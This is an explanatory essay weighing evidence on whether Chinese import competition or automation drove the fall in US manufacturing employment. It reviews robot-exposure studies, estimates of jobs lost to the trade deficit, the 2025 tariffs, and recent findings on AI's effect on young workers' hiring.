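Measures of routine work identify jobs that computers might take over, but they don't show what employers bought. Industrial robots are easier to count, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo released a study of them in 2017, which Miller covered at the time. The final version, *Robots and Jobs*, appeared in 2020. To measure a zone's exposure to robots, they multiplied each industry's growth in robots per thousand workers by its share of local employment. If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars, and carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the zone's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in European industries for much the same reason that the China studies used Chinese exports to other countries.

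In the 2020 version, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points compared with other zones, but lowered the national rate by only 0.2 points. The national effect is smaller because cheaper cars leave buyers everywhere with more money to spend, which creates jobs even in places without robots. A comparison between zones misses those jobs, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them with an economic model. Their national estimate of about 400,000 jobs lost between 1990 and 2007 depends on their assumptions about how much zones trade with each other, how much money robots save, and how many people stop working when wages fall. The 2017 version had put the loss as high as 670,000.

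Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens criticized the 2017 version, and the press coverage of it, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They considered the local estimates to be of high quality but the assumptions behind the national total largely unrealistic. They also pointed out that 670,000 jobs over 17 years is only about 40,000 a year. (The 2020 figure would make it about 24,000.)

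Acemoglu and Restrepo's own calculations implied that trade with China eliminated three times as many jobs as robots did from 1990 to 2007. Mishel and Bivens wrote that trade eliminated four times as many in the 2000s. Both can be true, because Chinese imports grew faster later in the period. If the total effect of robots over the 17 years is one unit, Chinese imports account for about one unit from 1990 to 1999 and two from 1999 to 2007. Two units in eight years is 0.25 a year, roughly four times the robots' average of 0.06.

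These figures cover only robots, so they are weak evidence about automation as a whole. Mishel and Bivens made the same point for the Economic Policy Institute. They inferred that automation overall had probably created jobs, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that other investment in information technology was associated with unchanged or higher local employment. That association doesn't establish that the investment created jobs, because growing places also tend to invest more. But Miller's defenders can't treat the robot estimate as a minimum for job losses from all automation either, because other technologies may have created more jobs than they eliminated.

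### From local differences to national totals

The China estimates also depend on inferring a national total from local differences. Suppose a town that competes with China loses 100 jobs, and a similar town that doesn't compete gains 40 because it takes over some of the first town's other business. The gap between them is 140 jobs, although the two towns together have lost only 60. Now suppose that weaker national spending costs each town another 30 jobs. The gap is still 140, but the combined loss is 120, so the total loss can't be worked out from the gap alone.

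To estimate a national figure from their regional results, Autor and colleagues assumed that Chinese imports reduced the total number of factory jobs and didn't just move them between regions. They justified this by the trade imbalance. Between the early 1990s and 2007, annual American imports from China rose by about $304 billion, while exports to China rose by only $47 billion. If exports had kept pace with imports, exporting regions could have gained the jobs that others lost.

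In *US Exports and Employment* (2019), Feenstra, Ma and Xu counted American exports to the whole world and found that job gains from export growth largely offset the losses from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. This is a good reason not to treat the China figures as the net effect of all trade. But it does not reduce the estimated losses from Chinese competition, because many of those exports would have grown even if China had never become a major manufacturer.

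Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, built a model of the whole economy in which workers gradually move between industries and states. They estimated that the China shock eliminated about 550,000 factory jobs, or 16 percent of the decline from 2000 to 2007. They also estimated that other sectors gained jobs and the country as a whole became slightly better off. The model includes the adjustments that regional comparisons miss, but its results depend on how easily workers in the model can change industries and states.

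The main estimates are that Chinese imports caused between a tenth and a quarter of the factory job losses in the 2000s. The remainder includes any effect of automation, but also the effects of recessions, weak demand, trade with other countries and anything else the studies did not measure. Houseman reviewed the research up to 2018 and noted that no study had covered all the ways trade affects employment. She found substantial evidence that trade contributed to the collapse in factory employment and little evidence that automation caused it. This difference may be partly because automation is harder to measure than imports.

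### Whether places and workers recovered

Standard economic theory had suggested that workers who lost jobs to imports would move to other industries or regions fairly quickly. In *The China shock* (2016), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reviewed the evidence and found that adjustment had been remarkably slow, and that wages and employment in the affected areas stayed depressed for at least a decade after the shock began.

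In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor and four co-authors used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the affected places gained more jobs than they had lost, but factory employment kept falling and the share of people with a job remained low. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and many paid poorly. They went largely to immigrants and to young adults who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Few former factory workers took them. Most of the original workers stayed in the area and kept working, but they never fully made up their lost earnings.

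## The public dispute over trade deficits, timing and tariffs

Miller's best-known critics mostly accepted her claim about the long run but objected to applying it to the years after 2000. Dean Baker, an economist who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, replied on his blog, Beat the Press, that over a long enough period automation "certainly swamps the impact of trade". But he had little doubt that over the previous 20 years the growing trade deficit had affected employment more than automation had.

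### How many jobs the deficit cost

Baker considered what would happen if American factories made enough extra goods to close the trade deficit, which was about $460 billion, or 2.6 percent of GDP. By his figures, manufacturing output would rise by just under 30 percent. If factory employment rose only half as much, by 15 percent, a workforce of 12 million would gain 1.8 million jobs.

Baker didn't explain why he chose a 15 percent discount, but some discount is reasonable. The trade deficit counts goods at their full price, including the materials, parts and services that went into them. His percentages imply manufacturing output of about $1.6 trillion, which only makes sense as value added, the part of the price that factories themselves contribute. Closing a $460 billion deficit would therefore raise value added by much less than $460 billion.

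The calculation also compares 2016 with balanced trade, although the country already had a trade deficit 20 years earlier. The deficit in manufactured goods was 1.4 percent of GDP in 1996 and 3 percent in 2014, according to a 2015 report from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). Counting only the growth in the deficit would cut Baker's 1.8 million to just under 1 million.

Baker made no matching estimate for automation, so even the full 1.8 million doesn't establish that trade did more than automation. He pointed out instead that productivity growth had slowed to 1 percent a year over the previous decade. But by writing "productivity growth (i.e. automation)", he made Miller's mistake in reverse, treating slow productivity growth as proof that there was little automation.

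EPI went much further than Baker and blamed growing trade deficits for the entire net loss of 3.6 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. Like Gordon and Ryu's later paper, the report starts from the slowdown in output growth, from 3.7 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2000–07 by its figures. EPI reasoned that factory employment would have been stable if output had kept growing at its earlier pace. It called the trade deficit the most important cause of the slowdown, but attributed all the lost jobs to it.

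The same report also measures output as real value added, which gives a much smaller number. By that measure, output grew 2.6 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. Growth of 3.7 percent a year would have made it about 7 percent higher by 2007, enough for roughly a million more jobs. The growth in the deficit could explain nearly all of those. The other 2.6 million lost jobs would then have to be due to faster productivity growth, although Houseman's objections about computers and cheap foreign parts apply to this measure too. The number of jobs that EPI's method attributes to trade can therefore more than triple depending on the measure of output.

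### Miller's second article

In March 2017 Miller published "Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs", about Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots. She wrote that the study added to the evidence that automation had been "the bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs", ahead of trade and offshoring. Yet by the study's own figures, trade with China had eliminated more jobs than robots had.

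Baker replied again, mainly about timing. Manufacturing productivity had grown quickly between 1970 and 2000 with very little job loss, because output grew too. The difference after 2000, he argued, was the trade deficit, which reached nearly 6 percent of GDP in 2005 and 2006.

The monthly job figures in EPI's report largely support him. Factory employment fell from 18.4 million in January 1970 to 17.2 million in December 2000, a loss of 7 percent in three decades. It then fell 20 percent in seven years. But employment also swung widely within the earlier period, falling from 19.6 million in mid-1979 to 16.7 million at the end of 1982 before roughly half of those jobs returned. Neither Baker's objection nor Campbell's similar argument proves that trade caused the collapse after 2000. Output could also have slowed because of the 2001 recession, or because Americans spent more of their money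 on services.

Baker also estimated that cutting the trade deficit by $380 billion would add 2.7 million factory jobs. Three months earlier, he had estimated that a larger cut of $460 billion would add only 1.8 million. The new estimate was higher because he now assumed employment would rise in full proportion to output, which nearly doubled the number of jobs per dollar of deficit reduction. Neither figure is a forecast, and both depend heavily on an assumption that Baker didn't test.

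### A steady decline and a sudden fall

Manufacturing's share of jobs also gives Miller's side a good case. In *Michael Strain challenges the widespread US view* (2026), Strain pointed out that the share fell fairly smoothly from the early 1950s until the 2008 financial crisis, with no obvious break in 2000 or 2001. Strain, who directs economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that this fits an explanation based mainly on productivity. He added that China's share of American imports was growing long before China joined the World Trade Organization, rising from 2.5 percent in 1989 to 8.2 percent in 2000. It then doubled to 16.4 percent by 2007.

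As with Lawrence's straight line, though, a smooth decline in the factory share of employment can hide a sudden fall in the number of factory jobs. Suppose factories employ 17 million of a country's 100 million workers. If total employment grows to 121 million while factory employment stays the same, the share drops from 17 to 14 percent. If total employment then stops growing and factories cut 3.6 million jobs, the share drops by another 3 points. The two periods look alike on a chart of the share, but factory jobs disappeared only in the second. The United States went through a less extreme version of this in the 1990s and 2000s.

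Strain also argued that the estimated job losses from China look small next to ordinary turnover, noting that around 425,000 manufacturing workers left or lost their jobs in a typical month between 2000 and 2007. This is a poor comparison for permanent job losses, because employers refilled most of the jobs those workers left. Over seven years, his monthly figure adds up to about 36 million departures, while the number of factory jobs fell by 3.4 million.

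The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made a longer case for the productivity explanation in *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs*. Manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs fell from 32 percent in 1955 to 8 percent in 2019, and half of that decline came while trade was, on average, balanced. This is strong evidence that the share could shrink without a trade deficit.

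CSIS also estimated the number of jobs lost to trade. Between 1991 and 2019, annual imports of manufactured goods grew by $1.9 trillion and exports by $1.4 trillion. CSIS calculated how each change affected output in the industries that make the goods and in those that supply them, then divided by output per worker. By this method, import growth displaced 8.9 million manufacturing workers and export growth required 5.4 million, for a net loss of 3.5 million jobs.

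The estimate of 3.5 million jobs lost to trade is hard to reconcile with the title. CSIS puts the fall in factory employment between 2000 and 2019 at 5.5 million, and employment had changed little in the 1990s, so trade would account for over 60 percent of the loss. The 5.5 million is probably too high, since EPI's figures show a loss of 5 million by the end of 2014, when employment was recovering. A smaller total would make trade's share larger. CSIS considered 3.5 million small because the whole economy gained 40 million jobs over the period. That is a fair answer to the claim that trade caused mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that productivity was the main reason factories lost workers.

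The calculation may overstate the effect of trade because it assumes that each extra dollar of imports replaced a dollar of American production, but Americans would not have bought some of those goods at American prices. EPI's and Baker's estimates have the same weakness, which is one reason their figures are so much higher than those from comparisons of industries and regions.

The countries with trade surpluses that Lawrence cited are better evidence for the productivity explanation. According to CSIS, manufacturing's share of employment in Germany fell from 40 percent in 1973 to 20.5 percent in 2012, a larger drop than the 16 points in the United States. Japan's share also fell, though CSIS describes the decline as small. Since manufacturing's share shrank even in these countries, America's would probably have shrunk considerably even with balanced trade.

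Trade may still have affected how far manufacturing's share of jobs fell. In 2012 that share was about 10 percent in the United States, 17.3 percent in Japan and about 20 percent in Germany. Germany's share had fallen by more percentage points than America's, but from a much higher starting point, so Germany lost roughly half of its share while the United States lost 60 percent. CSIS compared only shares, so its figures don't show whether the number of factory jobs in Germany or Japan fell anything like as sharply after 2000 as it did in the United States.

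### How opinion shifted

By May 2018 many economists had moved toward the trade explanation, Axios reported in *China blamed for destroying U.S. manufacturing* (2018). Houseman's work on the computer industry had persuaded several of them. Autor's shift was the most striking. In 2016 he had told Miller that automation's effect was far bigger over time, but he now told Axios that automation had been "overblown" and trade under-appreciated as explanations for what happened to American manufacturing. The two statements are compatible if the first was about many decades and the second about the 2000s, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

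Carl Frey, an Oxford economist known for a 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, disagreed. He told Axios that robots still had a significant impact after he controlled for Chinese imports. But the paper he was describing measured whether places with more robots gave Trump more votes in 2016. Robots could have shifted votes in Michigan without accounting for a large part of the country's lost factory jobs.

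An essay in City Journal, a policy magazine, cited Miller's headline as an example of mistaken conventional wisdom. It tested the Ball State method on the 1960s. With 1960 productivity, American factories would have needed 25 million workers to make what they made in 1970, but they employed 18 million. By that method, automation destroyed 7 million jobs in the 1960s, yet manufacturing employment grew over the decade because output rose 62 percent. The essay concluded that the new problem after 2000 was weak output, which it blamed on a range of public policies, not only trade.

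The essay also cited the makeup of the manufacturing workforce. If machines were replacing people on the shop floor, production workers should have become a smaller share of that workforce. Their share fell from 87 to 71 percent between 1947 and 1982, but it was still 70 percent in 2016. Closing a plant eliminates managers along with production workers, so a stable share fits plant closures better than shop-floor automation. However, software may have replaced factory office staff at the same time, which would have kept the share stable even if machines were replacing production workers.

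At a Democratic presidential debate on 15 October 2019, Andrew Yang, who had built his campaign around automation, warned about the jobs it would eliminate. Senator Elizabeth Warren answered that "the principal reason has been bad trade policy". Her jobs plan cited Houseman, whose employer, the Upjohn Institute, later described the dispute. The Associated Press sided with Yang in a fact-check that named automation as the primary cause of job losses. Jordan Weissmann of Slate objected that economists had no such consensus, and Paul Krugman wrote in the Times that the fact-check was wrong.

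As the Upjohn Institute reported them, neither Warren's statement nor the fact-check's verdict specified a period. Warren's claim is plausible for the years just after 2000, although "principal" goes beyond the estimates, which put China's share of the losses between a tenth and a quarter. The fact-check's verdict is easier to defend for the decades before 2000, provided it means productivity in general. Krugman made a more careful claim than either, writing that by reasonable estimates trade caused "a large share" of the factory job losses in the decade before the Great Recession.

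### Factory jobs since the 2025 tariffs

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and announced broad tariffs on 2 April, promising that "jobs and factories will come roaring back". In January, factories employed 12,673,000 people, according to official data cited by the commentary site fromeach in *MINUS 35,000 / ROARING BACK* (2026). FRED's *All Employees, Manufacturing* shows that the number had fallen to 12,580,000 by December.

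Manufacturing employment then began to rise. It reached 12,681,000 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In November, factories added another 13,000 jobs while the overall economy lost 6,000. That brings the total to about 12.7 million, roughly 20,000 more than when Trump took office.

Revised data may erase even this small gain. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its monthly survey against tax records that cover nearly all employers. Its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated that the survey had overcounted factory jobs in March 2026 by 67,000. If that correction stands, factory employment is still about 45,000 below its January 2025 level. The final figure is due in February 2027, and Goldman Sachs expects a smaller correction, according to Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing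 Employment Renaissance* (2026).

Other data are also less encouraging than the official monthly count. The economist Menzie Chinn noted in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026) that figures from the payroll company ADP show almost no growth in factory jobs, and that even in the official data the number of production workers has barely recovered. In *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (2026), he reported that the Federal Reserve had cut its estimate of how much manufacturing output has grown since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent.

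Most of the industries that are hiring are not the ones that lost the most to China. In the year to October 2026, makers of metal products added about 30,000 jobs, and makers of machinery, electrical equipment and electronics added between 17,000 and 20,000 each. Furniture makers cut about 8,000 jobs, and clothing makers cut about 7,000, or 9 percent of their workforce. Rainey, in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), credited November's factory hiring partly to heavy investment in artificial intelligence, which needs servers, cooling and electrical equipment. Some of the gain would probably have happened without tariffs.

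Trade could have caused the earlier losses even though tariffs haven't brought the jobs back. When a furniture plant closes, its workers find other jobs or retire, its suppliers close, and the owner sells the machines. A tariff 20 years later doesn't reverse any of this. A company that builds a new plant will probably use more machinery than the old one had, so a tariff could restore production without restoring most of the jobs. Tariffs also raise the price of imported steel and parts, which leads the factories that use them to cut jobs.

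A strong recovery would not have proved that trade was to blame either, because tariffs can create factory jobs by making foreign goods more expensive, whatever eliminated the original jobs. The record so far covers less than two years, includes a large investment boom and shows a change in employment of under 1 percent. It is a reasonable early test of Trump's promise but a very weak test of Miller's argument.

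### Office work after 2016

Miller's closing warning, that computers were learning office work, looked more urgent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In August 2023 the Times published her article *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk*. Her 2016 claim that creativity was among the safest kinds of work has held up poorly, because AI systems now write software and promotional copy, two of the creative tasks that McKinsey's researchers had considered hard to automate.

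AI's effect on jobs so far is clearest among the young. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and overall employment remained robust. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both results would be expected if employers were hiring fewer beginners instead of laying off existing staff. But as with the comparisons of commuting zones, a gap between more and less exposed workers doesn't measure how many jobs were lost nationally.
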